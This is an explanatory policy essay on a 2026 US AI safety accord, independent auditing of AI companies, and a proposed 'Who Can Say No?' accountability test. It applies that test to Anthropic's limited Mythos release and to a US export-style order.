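The accord was a notable change for the administration. According to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026), officials had distrusted many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism. But each company can choose its own auditor, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the document sets no single testing method. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports. The committee's independence will also vary between companies. At SpaceX,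 which owns xAI, the committee would belong to a board that Musk can replace.

The signatories agreed on dates at a White House meeting on 3 December, as CNA reports. By early December the record of the main promises looked like this:

| Promise | Due | Delivered so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: employee-like access for evaluators | No date | Begun; heavy redactions in METR's public findings |
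| OpenAI: the same access | No date | Four narrower assessments agreed |
| Accord: hire an outside auditor and form an internal monitoring team | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Accord: announce a process for internal controls | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Accord: have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Accord: board committee reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due; companies "will aim to" do it |

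These promises have dates, so they are easier to judge than most. In January anyone can ask each company for its auditor's name. It would be more useful to know what the auditor can see, who can dismiss it and whether it can publish its findings. The accord is almost entirely about whether models behave safely, so an auditor could approve every control at Anthropic or Google without looking at how the company chooses who gets access.

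### An outsider's power to stop a release

Even an excellent auditor of an AI company can only warn. Rosenbacke and colleagues contrast AI companies' evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor who displeases it. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. The researchers found that no leading AI company has described an outsider with the power to stop anything.

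A company that gave an outsider this power by contract would provide stronger evidence of good faith than any of the companies has so far, because a company that planned to release a dangerous model would be foolish to sign. A careful company would lose little if the outsider was competent, though it could fall behind rivals that had not signed. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest that such contracts take effect only once a set number of companies have signed.

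A supervisor's power to intervene also has to be credible. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concern about it for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Outsiders also can't judge a supervisor just by counting its interventions, because frequent interventions may mean that the supervisor is alert or that the company is careless.

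Governments already have some of this power, as the US directive of June 2026 showed. But an official who can stop a release is also a gatekeeper, so people need evidence that the official deserves trust.

### The "Who Can Say No?" test

The full test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose works for companies and governments alike. Anyone with power over a frontier model should publish four things:

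- a named person who made the decision and can explain it afterwards, not a committee or a job title
- the date when the arrangement took effect or will do so
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge
- a stop that somebody has used, or has tested while independent observers watched, or else an honest statement that neither has happened

An answer missing any of the four counts as no answer. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could profit if companies adopted the test, but anyone can apply it for free.

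Here it is applied to Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and to the US government's order in June cutting off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5:

| Item | Anthropic, April 2026 | US government, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Unknown. A 2024 policy left release decisions to two executives, but it is unclear who chose the partners | Met. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary |
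| Date | Met. 7 April | Met. 12 June |
| Number | Unmet. Anthropic counted partners and software flaws, not refusals or changed decisions | Unmet. The letter gave no details of the concern, let alone a count of challenges |
| Stop used or tested | Met. Anthropic kept the model off general sale | Met. Both models went offline for 18 days |

The government does slightly better on this test, although its decision was probably the worse of the two. Anthropic could point to a specific danger, while the technique that alarmed officials seems to have added almost nothing to what public models could do. The test can't detect this difference because it doesn't cover the reasons for a decision. It shows whom to hold responsible, but someone still has to ask that person for the evidence.

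The test also needs to change to help people who want access. Rosenbacke and colleagues were mainly worried about dangerous systems that nobody stops, so they ask who can say no. Anthropic and Lutnick pass that part easily because both said no. A refused applicant needs to know who can overrule the refusal, and whether that person has ever done so. Anthropic later admitted more partners and Lutnick withdrew his order, but both were revising their own decisions. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after a company sued over it, so the case did not show whether a judge would have overturned it.

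Both decisions fail on this extra item. Either gatekeeper could improve its record without a new law. Anthropic could publish how many people apply to its Cyber Verification Program each month, how many it refuses and how many refusals it reverses after a complaint. The Commerce Department could do the same for its orders to AI developers. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these totals. If a gatekeeper refused hundreds of applicants and never reversed a decision, outsiders would have good reason to ask whether anyone reads the complaints.
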